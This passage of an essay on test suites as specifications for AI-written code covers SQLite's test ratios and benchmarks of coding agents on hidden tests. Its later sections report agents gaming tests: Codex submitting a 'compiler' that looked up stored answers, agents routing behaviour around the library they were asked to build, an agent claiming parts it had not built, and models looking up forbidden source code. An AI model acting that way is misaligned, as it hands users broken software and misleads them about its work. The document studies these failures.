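Examples can therefore be shorter than the shortest program by at most the size of the learner, including the few instructions that join the two parts. The P3 learner must contain an interpreter for the language and a search procedure, which take far more than 31 bits, so the experiments stayed far below this limit.

A coding model has billions of parameters, so the limit alone would allow tests to be much shorter than any ordinary program, but this is possible only where those parameters contain something about the program. For a function that returns the symbol of a chemical element from its atomic number, three tests, for hydrogen, helium and lithium, would probably be enough for a model to write all 118 symbols correctly. If the function instead returns a firm's own codes for 118 products, and the codes follow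 no pattern, three tests give the model no information about the other 115. Somebody has to supply every code, in the tests or elsewhere. Late fees, discounts and other local rules also have to be supplied, but the functions in whenwords did not, because the models had probably been trained on similar ones.

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses this idea to bound the number of tests needed. Its procedure uses a language model to assign a probability to each possible Python program. Suppose the model gives probability *p* to the right behaviour and, before each test, gives no single answer more than an even chance. Then the procedure settles on a program after at most log₂(1/*p*) tests, rounded down. That is 9 tests if *p* is one in a thousand and 29 if it is one in a billion. The chosen program is right unless the model gave a higher probability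 to some wrong behaviour that also passes the tests.

If a model has no information about the 1,000 arbitrary bytes in the previous section, each test answer gives it eight bits. The same formula then gives 1,000 tests, one for each byte, so there is no saving.

### Short programs and familiar programs

The element symbols also show that a familiar program needn't be short. A learner whose only preference is for short programs would need tests for nearly all 118 elements, because no simple rule generates their symbols.

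Such a learner would also do badly with `late_fee`, because this program passes all six tests and is much shorter than the original:

```
return 2**((days-1)//30)//2*25
```

The shorter program counts the full 30-day periods that have passed and doubles the fee with each one after the first. The fees for the first four periods are correct: 0, 25, 50 and 100. But on day 121 the fee becomes 200, and on day 5,000 it has 52 digits. The learner would return this program, or an even shorter one, long before it reached the real one. A language model would probably write the four bands, because people usually write such functions that way. For ordinary software, a preference for familiar programs is therefore more useful than a preference for short ones.

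Knowing other programs can also make a learner need more tests. Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo consider a learner that stores learned programs in a library and can call each with one instruction. They prove that for almost any program, some library would increase the teaching size, because a stored program also fits the examples and now comes before the intended program in the learner's order. They call this interposition.

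Suppose a firm's old records treat every fourth year as a leap year, including 1900. Once the tests have established the four-year cycle, a learner that favors short programs would not add an exception for century years. A language model trained on text about the real calendar probably would, so the firm would need another test to check that the code treats 1900 as a leap year.

### Evidence on simplicity in language models

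The first direct test of language models on teaching sets, *Think Big, Teach Small* (Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues, 2021), is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers gave GPT-2, GPT-3 and 30 people teaching sets for P3 programs and asked for the outputs on new inputs, without telling them anything about P3. Across 300 programs, the largest version of GPT-3 got 18% of the outputs right from the teaching set alone, and 43% after five more examples. The figures were 37% and 75% for programs with one or two instructions, and 10% and 22% for those with seven or eight. In a smaller trial with eight programs, GPT-3 did better on average than the people.

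The decline with program length suggests that GPT-3 learned simple rules more easily. But the smallest teaching set was rarely enough. One would expect this if what is simple for a model differs from what is simple in P3, because a teaching set is minimal only for the learner it was designed for.

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, a theoretical paper from 2025, argues that the way large language models learn favors short programs. It derives a link between their training and Solomonoff's theory of induction, which gives shorter programs more weight. This link may help explain why a few examples are often enough, but it doesn't show how many tests a particular model needs for a particular program.

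Experiments on later models have had mixed results. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tested GPT-4 on labelled strings of bits with two possible rules. In the simpler rule, the label was the first bit, and in the other it was the majority of three other bits. GPT-4 labelled new strings by the simpler rule when both rules fitted the examples, and by the majority rule when only that one fitted. Teaching theory requires this behaviour, but GPT-4 had only two rules to choose between.

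Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, set a harder task. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, facts about invented kinds of creature and asked for hypotheses to explain some observations. All the models scored above 80% when the classification had one level and only one hypothesis was missing, but accuracy fell significantly with deeper classifications and several missing hypotheses. The models often produced hypotheses that explained all the observations but weren't the simplest. In the paper's example, a poor answer lists rats and squirrels separately as mammals instead of stating that all rodents are mammals. Similarly, a program with a separate branch for each tested case passes the tests but doesn't implement the general rule.

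These puzzles are very different from ordinary software, where a model can also use names, comments and existing code. They are reasonable evidence that models have some preference for simple rules, but not that this preference is reliable enough to replace tests.

### Finding the right examples

A teacher choosing the smallest teaching set has to know the program and compare it with every shorter one. Developers who write tests before the code exists can't do this, and they need many more examples if they pick inputs without knowing the shorter programs. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) gives a standard estimate for a learner that tries short programs first and receives random examples. The number of examples that is enough for this learner grows roughly in proportion to the program's length times the logarithm of the number of available symbols. For the P3 shift program, this product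 is about 31 before accounting for the required accuracy, whereas a teacher needs only two examples.

The theory also assumes that the learner checks every example correctly. In *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) study learners that make mistakes. They gave GPT-5-nano, a small model, numbers divisible by exactly one of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and asked which one. With numbers whose divisibility the model rarely misjudged, it chose the wrong divisor less than 10% of the time. With other numbers it was sometimes wrong more than half the time, and occasionally every time. Stronger models make almost no such mistakes on this task. A coding agent can largely avoid the problem by running the tests instead of working out the results itself.

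Chan and Cotterell's procedure partly solves the problem of choosing examples, because the software looks for them:

1. The model writes a number of candidate programs that fit the examples so far.
2. The software runs them on a sample of inputs and groups together those that give the same outputs.
3. It picks the input whose answer would best separate the groups, and asks for the right output.
4. It discards the programs that get this input wrong, and asks the model for new ones if too few remain.
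5. It stops when one group has more than half of the total probability.

The person answering the questions doesn't need to know the program or the other candidates. If the candidates for `late_fee` included both the four bands and the doubling fee, the software could ask for the fee on day 121, and the answer would exclude one of them. But it can ask only about differences between candidates that show up on the sampled inputs. If every candidate has the same mistake, or the candidates differ only on day 60 and the sample doesn't include that day, the software won't ask the relevant question.

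The researchers tested this on 1,114 Python functions with the names removed, using six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and an automatic source of correct answers. Starting from one example, the best model returned a correct program for 33% of the functions, after seeing an average of about 11 examples in total. Starting from ten, it returned a correct program for 42%, after seeing about 20. When the same model chose the questions and decided when to stop, it was correct for 25% of the functions starting from one example and 30% starting from ten. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better.

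All six models were also overconfident. Before any questions were asked, the group of programs to which a model assigned the highest probability was right far less often than that probability suggested. The procedure therefore often stopped too early, with a wrong program that fitted every example so far.

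## How large real test suites are beside their code

SQLite's developers count 590 times as many lines of tests as code, much more than the guess that complete tests would be 100 times as long as the code. Version 3.42.0 of the database engine, from 2023, has about 155,800 lines of C, excluding blank lines and comments, and 92,053,100 lines of tests. However, nearly all of the test lines are data that a program generated, and the total probably includes them twice.

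### The parts of SQLite's suite

Most of the tests belong to three collections. The oldest is a set of scripts in the TCL programming language, which the developers run as they work. TH3, written in C and the database query language SQL, tests every branch of SQLite's core in both directions. The SQL Logic Test (SLT) is the comparison with rival database engines mentioned earlier, and it contains 7.2 million queries.

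The public page doesn't give a line count for every part, but its source file does. SQLite's *Documentation Source Text* (2020) lists the counts, usually with the commands that produced them. It gives 90,489,494 lines for the SLT data at version 3.32.0. If the total for version 3.42.0 still uses that figure, it breaks down like this:

| Part | Lines | Multiple of SQLite's code |
|---|---|---|
| SLT data | 90,489,000 | 581 |
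| TH3 | 1,055,000 | 6.8 |
| TCL scripts | 480,000 | 3.1 |
| C code that runs the TCL and SLT tests | 29,000 | 0.2 |

Without the SLT data, the tests are about 10 times as long as the code. That still includes generated code, because TH3 is a program that writes test programs in C, and the published count is of the C. According to SQLite's *TH3*, well over 500,000 lines of source produced over 850,000 lines of C in 2018. If the proportion is still about the same, the TH3 source is roughly four times as long as SQLite, and all the tests that people maintain are about seven times as long.

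### How the query data is made

SQLite's *About Sqllogictest* explains how to produce SLT data without working out any answers by hand:

1. A script fills in query templates at random and writes out thousands or millions of queries.
2. Another database engine, such as MySQL, runs them, and the test program copies its answers into the file.
3. SQLite runs the same queries, and the test program reports any answer that differs.

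Zhong and Rigger (2024), in *Understanding and Reusing Test Suites Across Database Systems*, print a typical test, shown here without its comment:

```
skipif mysql
query I rowsort label-11
SELECT ALL 62 / ( + - 2 )
----
-31
```

The query divides 62 by −2, and the line below the dashes gives the expected answer. The first line skips the test on MySQL, where `/` doesn't produce a whole number. A random generator often produces expressions like "plus minus 2", which few people would write. DoltHub's *SQL Correctness* describes testing the database Dolt with 5.9 million SLT queries, many of which a person would struggle to reason about. One includes a search for a number that is both at least 7 and at most 2.

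### A probable double count

The command that counts the SLT lines uses the standard tool `wc` to count the lines in each file, then adds up the numbers `wc` prints. When `wc` counts several files, it also prints their total, so the command counts every line twice. For two files of 3 and 5 lines, `wc` prints 3, 5 and 8, which add up to 16 instead of 8.

The project's records suggest that this happened. SQLite's *Documentation Source Text* (2009) lists 45,241,898 lines for 1,120,640,686 bytes of SLT data. The 2011 version lists 90,489,494 lines, although the data is less than 0.01% larger. Half of that is 45,244,747, only 2,849 more than in 2009. The 2020 version lists the same number of lines for slightly less data, so the developers don't seem to have recounted since 2011.

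With this correction, SQLite's tests are about 300 times as long as its code, not 590. The fair ratio is even lower, because `wc` counts the blank lines between SLT tests, while the count of SQLite's code excludes blank lines.

### Why the ratio fell

In 2011, SQLite reported 1,177 times as many lines of tests as of code for version 3.7.8. The ratio has since halved. The table gives the published figures in thousands of lines, including SQLite's 2017 figures, with the double count left in. The last column assumes that the SLT count stayed the same.

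| Version | Code | All tests | Ratio | Ratio without SLT data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7.8 (2011) | 77.6 | 91,392.4 | 1,177 | 11.6 |
| 3.16.2 (2017) | 122.9 | 91,596.1 | 745 | 9.0 |
| 3.32.0 (2020) | 142.7 | 91,900.0 | 644 | 9.9 |
| 3.42.0 (2023) | 155.8 | 92,053.1 | 590 | 10.0 |

SQLite's code doubled in length while the total for its tests grew by less than 1%. Without the SLT data, the tests grew by 73%, partly because SQLite's developers don't consider a bug fixed until they have added tests that would reveal it. The ratio of tests to code without SLT data has stayed close to 10, so it describes the developers' habits much better than the published ratio.

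### Full coverage and wrong answers

Every release of SQLite since August 2009 has had full branch coverage of the core, and the developers also use mutation testing, described earlier. Yet fuzzers, which are programs that generate huge numbers of strange inputs, kept finding bugs. The first effective one, which appeared in 2014, mostly made SQLite crash or fail an internal check, but in a few cases SQLite returned a wrong answer. Manuel Rigger, who wrote the study with Zhong, built fuzzers that look specifically for wrong answers and found many. Most of these bugs involved obscure conversions between data types, and a good number were in unreleased features.

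SQLite's developers think that aiming for full coverage can even make a program more vulnerable to fuzzers. Careful programmers add checks for situations that should never occur. No test can reach the code behind these checks, so developers who want full coverage have a reason to delete them, and a fuzzer may then trigger one of those situations. SQLite's developers keep the checks but exclude them from coverage measurements. They now use most of their computer time for testing on fuzzing.

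SQLite's tests are 300 times as long as its code, yet they still have not determined all its answers. By design, SLT does not test speed, memory use or what happens when several users change the data at once. The developers also warn that maintaining full coverage probably isn't worth the work for a typical application.

### Ordinary projects

*A Large-Scale Study on the Usage of Testing Patterns* (2017) found test files in only 17% of roughly 82,000 open-source projects, though the share was 67% among large projects. On average, there were six lines of tests for every 100 lines of other code. If this average includes the projects with no tests, the rest averaged about 35 lines per 100.

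Well-tested projects have more test code. *On How Developers Test Open Source Software Systems* (2007) cites earlier reports that tests made up 33% to 50% of a system's code, or half a line to one line of tests for each line of other code. It also shows that the amount of test code is a poor measure of its quality. Tests made up about 7% of the code in both Checkstyle, which checks the style of Java programs, and ArgoUML, which draws software diagrams. Depending on the measure, they covered 57% to 84% of Checkstyle but only 9% to 22% of ArgoUML. Checkstyle's developers had used a coverage tool to decide what to test next.

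### Projects that use agents

Coding agents write tests in similar proportions. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examines pull requests, or proposed code changes, that five agents made to popular projects in 2025. The share that included test changes rose from 31% in January to 52% in July. Among those pull requests, the median ratio of changed test lines to other changed lines was 0.42 for Claude Code and Cursor, 0.56 for Devin, 0.61 for Codex and 0.87 for Copilot. These figures count added and deleted lines, so they don't measure the size of the finished suites. But at these rates, the tests an agent adds will usually be shorter than its code.

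Agents may still write more tests than the people they work with. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of commits by agents included tests, against 13% of other commits. But agents may simply be more common in projects with many tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared pull requests within the same project, using 114,134 accepted ones from 391 Java projects. Across all projects, 60.1% of pull requests with detectable agent involvement changed tests, as did 59.4% of those without. Within a project, though, and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request changed tests were 1.65 times as high when an agent was involved.

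Agents were also more likely to add tests and less likely to revise or delete them. If this continues, test suites will keep growing, and more of their text may describe behaviour that nobody wants any more.

More tests don't necessarily cover the code that agents change. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor et al., 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by agents. The projects' existing tests executed 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27% in Python. In nearly two thirds of the Python cases, they executed none of the changed lines. An agent can change what unexecuted lines do without making any of those tests fail.

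"Vibe-coded" projects, whose developers describe what they want and barely review the result, are the closest to the proposal to leave code unread. In *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026) found 335 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub whose developers label them vibe-coded. Only 53% had test files, compared with about 90% of popular projects. The vibe-coded projects with tests had a median of 13 test files, compared with 235 to 327 in the popular groups.

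Vibe coding is probably not the main cause of the difference. In a control group of projects with similar languages, ages and popularity, 57% had tests, with a median of 15 files. The share of vibe-coded projects with tests also rose from 18% for those started in February and March 2025 to 72% for those started in October and November 2026. Still, many developers who don't read the code have no tests to read instead.

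### One suite for several programs

A suite that several programs share can be very long without adding much work for any one of them. SLT is such a suite because it consists almost entirely of standard SQL. Zhong and Rigger ran it on SQLite, MySQL, PostgreSQL and DuckDB, and the last three each passed over 98% of the tests, excluding those that crashed an engine or made it hang.

The four engines also differ greatly in size and design. MySQL has about 3.5 million lines of code and runs as a separate server, whereas SQLite has about 241,000 by the same researchers' count and runs inside the program that uses it. The 45 million lines of SLT data are therefore about 13 times as long as MySQL and 190 times as long as SQLite. The suite is equally demanding in both cases, so the ratio reflects the size of the engine more than how fully the tests specify it.

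MySQL and SQLite are very different databases, yet both pass nearly all of the 7.4 million test cases, so even a suite that large can leave much unspecified. Tests for the remaining differences have to be specific to one product. PostgreSQL's own suite has only 36,677 cases, but it covers a wider range of commands, and 31% of its statements are not standard SQL. Some of its tests check how the engine plans to carry out a query, which other engines have no reason to copy.

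Product-specific tests can also depend on software outside the test files. Zhong and Rigger ran DuckDB's tests on DuckDB itself through a different interface, and over 1,000 failed. In a sample of 100 failures, 77 came from differences between the interfaces, such as how they print a list. DuckDB's usual test program also accepts numbers within 1% of the stored answer. A line that lists 4999 as the answer doesn't show that 4999.5 will pass too, so counting the lines in the test files leaves out part of what the tests specify.

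### What line counts measure

The length of a suite depends heavily on how its developers write it down. The complete suite of example tests for `late_fee` has 65,536 lines, but each of the four properties that could replace it fits in a one-line loop, such as this one for days 31 to 60:

```
for d in range(31, 61): assert late_fee(d) == 25
```

Together, the four loops still run a test for every day.

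SQLite's developers use loops in the same way. To test what happens when memory runs out, they make the first request for memory fail, then repeat the operation with the second request failing, and so on until the operation finishes without a failure. One short loop runs a separate test for each request. TH3's 50,362 test cases become about 2.4 million tests in a full-coverage run and 248.5 million in the longer run before a release. One of the fuzzers needs even less text, trying at least 500 million variations a day from 336 starting files.

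SLT, by contrast, stores every query and answer in full. Anyone with the scripts that generate the queries and the engine that answers them could reproduce the data, so by the measure used earlier, the 1.12 gigabytes contain no more information than the scripts and engine do.

No one has to read the data, either. At one line per second, 45 million lines would take more than six years of full-time work. A sensible reviewer would read the scripts instead and trust the other engine's answers, at least where several engines agree. But the tests that people maintain are about seven times the length of the code, so a newcomer would take longer to read them than to read SQLite itself, unless a line of tests takes less than a seventh of the time a line of code does. In this case the critics are probably right that reading the tests doesn't save time, although a reviewer who already knows the suite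 only has to read what has changed.

The guess of 100 times the code's length is therefore too low for SQLite if the recorded queries count as tests, and far too high if only the tests that people maintain do. Neither figure gives the length of a complete suite, because SQLite doesn't have one. For ordinary projects the guess is too high by a factor of at least 100, but their suites are even less complete. With six lines of tests per 100 lines of code, or even 60, a suite of example tests can't state all the separate decisions in a typical business application. Most developers who rely on such tests have already accepted that some behaviour is free to change, which is the second half of the critics' dilemma.

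## How code that passes its tests does on hidden ones

A model writing a program has to decide any behaviour that the test suite leaves open. The visible tests can't show whether it chose what the user wanted, so researchers grade the finished program with hidden tests of other behaviour the user asked for. Several groups did this with whole programs in 2026. Their results range from a "compiler" that failed every hidden test to a copy of a 16,000-line program that failed one test in 2,001.

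### Single features and their combinations

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (110,000 lines). For each program, the agent received a written specification, starter code, and visible tests it could run any number of times.

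Each visible test checks one feature, while the hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires to work together. For a database, separate visible tests check that a query can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, and a hidden test may do all three in one query. On average, each task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones, and the reference version passes them all.

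In about 2,000 runs, scores on the visible tests were nearly always close to perfect, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The researchers measure the gap by subtracting the hidden pass rate from the visible one, so a program that passes every visible test and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

Longer programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code according to the paper's summary, and by 27 according to its detailed results. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. But the fit has an R² of only 0.21, so length accounts for about a fifth of the variation and is a poor predictor of the gap in any particular run.

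Length may not be the cause either, because the visible suites didn't grow with the programs. The nine shortest programs averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or about one test for every 96 lines. The eight longest averaged 45,600 lines and 54 tests, or one for every 844 lines. The tests for the longer programs therefore left far more behavior unspecified. To separate the effect of length from that of sparser tests, somebody would have to repeat the experiment with suites that grow in proportion to the code.

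### Gaming or incompetence

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. At least one of their runs fits that description. When asked to build a C compiler, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The compiler Codex submitted looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. That compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

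This is the extreme case described earlier, a program that only stores the tested answers. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software controlling the agent ranked attempts by their visible scores, so it selected the table over the compiler. The researchers' selection rule was therefore partly responsible for the result.

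Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. When a query joined employees to departments and grouped the result by department, the grouping code couldn't find the columns from the second table. The researchers don't consider this failure deliberate.

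A gap can arise without any gaming because the hidden tests are harder. Suppose a program written without gaming the tests handles each feature correctly in 90% of its uses, and its errors are independent. It passes 90% of single-feature tests but only 73% of tests that combine three features, a gap of 17 points. The researchers argue that a program that meets the specification would pass both suites. That is correct, but a program that fails the hidden suite was not necessarily gaming the visible one.

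On SpecBench, Carlini's C compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Gaming can't explain the gap, because nobody had used SpecBench's tests while building the compiler. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that the compiler accepted, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The compiler had passed every program in a GCC suite of over 900, but that suite checks only valid programs. This supports the earlier suggestion that missing tests are partly to blame for such gaps.

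Differences between models also suggest that the gap mostly measures competence. In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rebuild existing programs, gave them internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of AI judges decided that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cheated on 36% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT-5 mini, a much weaker model, on 1%. The cheating was usually looking up the original source code. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are rough. But if SpecBench's gaps came mainly from cheating, we would expect stronger models to have larger gaps.

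Detecting when code has gamed its tests requires reading the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model acting as judge was very good at detecting clear cases of gaming, and that hidden tests improved detection only slightly. It also observed explicit gaming by both Codex and Claude Code.

Whether an agent can't make features work together or just hasn't, a developer who never reads the code gets a broken program, but the remedy may differ. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features and left the hidden suite unchanged. On a database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. The agent could evidently make the features work together but hadn't done so until a test required it. On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved. Those agents probably couldn't do the work, and more tests don't help much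 in that case.

### A perfect score without the library

A test suite that covers everything on the screen can still miss what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had GitHub's Copilot agent rebuild a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, a collection of web page components. The original uses the web framework React, and the agent had to produce a reusable library for Angular, another framework. The agent could read and run the original.

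The researchers wrote 222 tests, each comparing one behaviour with the original's. A library displays nothing on its own, so the tests operate a demo page in a browser. Of the 18 runs, half used Claude Opus 4.7 and half used GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run them and see the names of those that failed, but it couldn't read the test code. Half of those 12 runs included a warning to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

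When the agents had no access to the tests, their libraries passed between 148 and 189 of them. With access, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. In the other run, a GPT agent never ran the suite, and its library passed 161.

The researchers then checked whether the library or the demo page performed four of the table's functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard. In all six runs without the tests, the library performed all four. But in seven of the 12 runs with access to the tests, the demo page used its own code for at least one function instead of using the library. There were 20 such cases in total. In eight of them, the library had no working version of the function, and in the other 12 it had one that the demo never called.

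To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for a function and ran the tests again. In one GPT run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run with the same perfect score, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail. Another GPT run produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, although the agent reported that it had built reusable parts.

Whether a missing library counts as observable depends on who the user is. Someone looking at the demo page can't tell, but a programmer who tries to use the library on another page finds out immediately. A different suite could have caught most of what was missing. The agents without tests hadn't built demo pages, so the researchers wrote one for each of their libraries and ran the 222 tests on those pages. If they had graded every run this way, at least the eight missing functions would have lowered the scores.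 The 12 unused functions may or may not work, since no test reached them.

Four of Claude's six runs with access to the tests scored 222 and used the library for all four functions, which is better than any run without the tests. But these four lacked the packaging file and the agent's own tests, both of which Claude had supplied every time it worked without the suite. Claude bypassed the library only in runs without the warning, while GPT-5.5 bypassed it whenever it ran the tests, with or without the warning.

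It's unclear from the agents' own words whether this was gaming. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds deliberate. But several agents ended by describing a complete library when they hadn't built one, and Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents hadn't noticed the difference. The study covered only one task and two models, so it shows that such failures happen, but not how common they are.

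### Whole programs rebuilt from a runnable original

The best results come from a benchmark in which the agent can look up the intended behaviour. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with the evaluation group METR, agents rebuild command-line programs, which take typed commands and output text. The agent receives the program's documentation and some sample tests. It can run the original program on any input but can't see its source code or use the internet.

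The 25 programs include Unix tools, programming language interpreters, and compression and cryptography software. Each has hundreds to thousands of tests, about 34% of them hidden on average. The copy's output must match the original's exactly, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes. Epoch AI hides some tests because an agent that could see them all might store the answers, as Codex did with its compiler. It also grades the copy on a separate system without the original, so the copy can't pass its inputs to the original.

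Claude Opus 4.7 was in the lead when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the benchmark in June. It had solved 56% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a set of tools for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best copies passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, but the benchmark still counts them as failures because they failed one test on a rarely used command for editing dates.

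Models released since June would probably do better, but Epoch AI warns that scores on its current leaderboard aren't comparable with those in its paper. The leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and allows 10 billion tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, while the paper allowed 1 billion for most programs.

Passing every hidden test is good evidence that code handles ordinary inputs correctly, but it does little to rule out rare errors like the wrong fee on day 5,000. Suppose a program has 1,000 tests, and 340 of them, chosen at random, are hidden. A copy that is wrong on 1% of inputs like those in the tests would pass all 340 only about 3% of the time, but a copy that is wrong on one input in 10,000 would pass them all about 97% of the time.

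The models may also have seen the original source code in training, since most of these programs are public. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they seemed to have memorised. So memorisation probably isn't the main explanation, though it may have helped.

The main limitation for the proposal to review only tests is that the sample tests were not the whole specification. An agent could also run the original program, for example to see what gotree did with an empty file. New software usually has no original to run, so the agent has to guess or ask.

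### ProgramBench and behaviour that agents can't find

ProgramBench (Yang and colleagues) has almost the same design as MirrorCode, but models did far worse on it. Its standard version also gives the agent documentation and an original program that it can run but not read, without internet access. The 200 programs have a median of 8,635 lines of code and 770 tests, and all the tests are hidden. In May 2026, none of nine models rebuilt a single program well enough to pass every test. The best model, again Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July even GPT-5.5 solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

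Requiring a perfect score makes the results look worse than the programs are. If a copy has a 99.5% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it has only about a 2% chance of passing all 770. But MirrorCode also requires a perfect score, so the requirement can't explain the difference between the two benchmarks.

Critics argue that some of ProgramBench's tasks are impossible because the hidden tests check behaviour that no agent could reasonably discover. In an extreme case, a program might behave differently when somebody types a secret word, and an agent could run the original for days without finding it. One critic found a less extreme example in seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, where the hidden tests use two commands that aren't in the documentation given to the agent.

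Yang and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that the agent can run any command a test uses, and so can discover any behaviour the tests expect. They also checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented command or option. The seqtk example contradicts that finding, unless the two sides count different things as documentation. Their general argument is also limited, because an agent can learn what a command does by running it only if it already knows the command exists.

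Another complaint is that in some tasks the original program fails some of the tests, about a tenth of them in one case. This is less serious because the researchers discard any test that the original doesn't pass reliably, so those tests don't count against a copy.

Undiscoverable tests might explain why no copy was perfect, but probably not why so few passed even 95%. For a program with the median number of tests, 770, a copy has to fail at least 39 to fall below 95%. Chen and colleagues traced some failures to behaviour that the agent had already found. In rebuilding gomplate, which fills in text templates, GPT-5.5 listed all the program's function groups at its fourth step, but never mentioned six of them again and left them out of the finished program, which failed 126 tests as a result. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read the correct definition of a function near the start, wrote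 it down wrongly about 50 steps later, and repeated the mistake through five revisions. Its program failed 25 of the 43 tests for that function.

Chen and colleagues therefore split the work between two agents. One explores the original and writes down what it does, and the other builds the copy from those notes. Across four models, this raised the share of tests passed by between 6.9% and 21.3%. The hidden tests were the same as before, so the improvement came entirely from behaviour that agents could discover.

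### What separates the good results from the bad

The four experiments differ most in what the agent could consult and which of the grading tests it could run:

| Experiment | Original to consult | Grading tests the agent could run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecBench | None supplied | Only those of single features | Near-perfect on visible tests, up to 100 points lower on hidden ones |
| Fluent UI, no access to tests | Yes, with its code | None | 148 to 189 of 222 |
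| Fluent UI, access to tests | Yes, with its code | All 222 | 221 or 222 in 11 of 12 runs, often without a usable library |
| MirrorCode | Yes, run only | About two thirds | 56% of tasks solved by the best model at launch |
| ProgramBench | Yes, run only | None | No task solved at launch |

Being able to run the original program is evidently not enough. Agents could do so in ProgramBench and in the Fluent UI runs without tests, but they stopped long before their copies matched it. ProgramBench allowed up to 1,000 steps per program, yet runs with GPT-5.4 averaged only 16 model calls, and those with Opus 4.7 averaged 93 and cost $3.81, compared with $251 for gotree. One likely reason is that a failing test shows an agent that its work is unfinished, whereas an agent with only the original program finds just the differences it thinks to check for. MirrorCode's larger budgets must also have helped,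 and no experiment has separated the effect of the budget from that of the tests.

More work doesn't help if the visible tests check the wrong things. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and hidden test results in SpecBench persisted as the search went on. The worst gaps often grew, because each additional attempt was another chance to find a program that did well only on the visible tests. In MirrorCode, the visible and hidden tests come from the same collection, so fixing visible failures is likely to fix many hidden ones too, whereas SpecBench's hidden tests are of a different kind from its visible ones. A developer who relies on a test suite should therefore trust the program much more on inputs that resemble the tests than on new combinations of features.

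Program size also matters. In ProgramBench, all the models did better on small command-line tools than on the video software FFmpeg or the 278,000-line PHP interpreter. But the success with gotree shows that an agent can handle 16,000 lines when it has a good set of tests and an original program to compare with.

Stronger models leave smaller gaps, and the models in these experiments date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the scores probably understate how well current models do. The bias towards whatever the tests check may be harder to remove. In SpecBench's comparison of three search methods, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 still had gaps of about 43 to 48 points under every method.

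A developer can copy MirrorCode's method by withholding a third of the tests from the agent and running them only at the end. If some fail, the developer will want to tell the agent which ones, but once the agent knows, those tests are no longer hidden. The Fluent UI agents never read the test code, but the names of the failing tests were enough for them to reach 222.

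## Speed, design and other behaviour that no test fixes

Hidden tests cover only the behaviour that researchers thought to check, but users depend on much more. Hyrum Wright, who worked on migrations of low-level software at Google, noticed what programmers now call Hyrum's law: once an interface has enough users, each of its observable behaviours has somebody depending on it, whatever the documentation promises. For widely used software, this makes a weak form of the critics' fifth premise true, since "somebody" may be one person with an unusual script.

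### Hyrum's law at GitHub

On 30 January 2023, GitHub slightly changed how it compresses downloadable archives of a project's source code. GitHub's *Git archive checksums may change* (2023) pointed out that the files inside were the same. But the compressed archives could have different checksums, which are short codes computed from all the bytes of a file. Build tools, which assemble programs from downloaded parts, compare a file's checksum with a stored value to detect damage or tampering. Bazel (2023), which makes one of these tools, reported that builds broke for all its users who had relied on the checksums staying the same.

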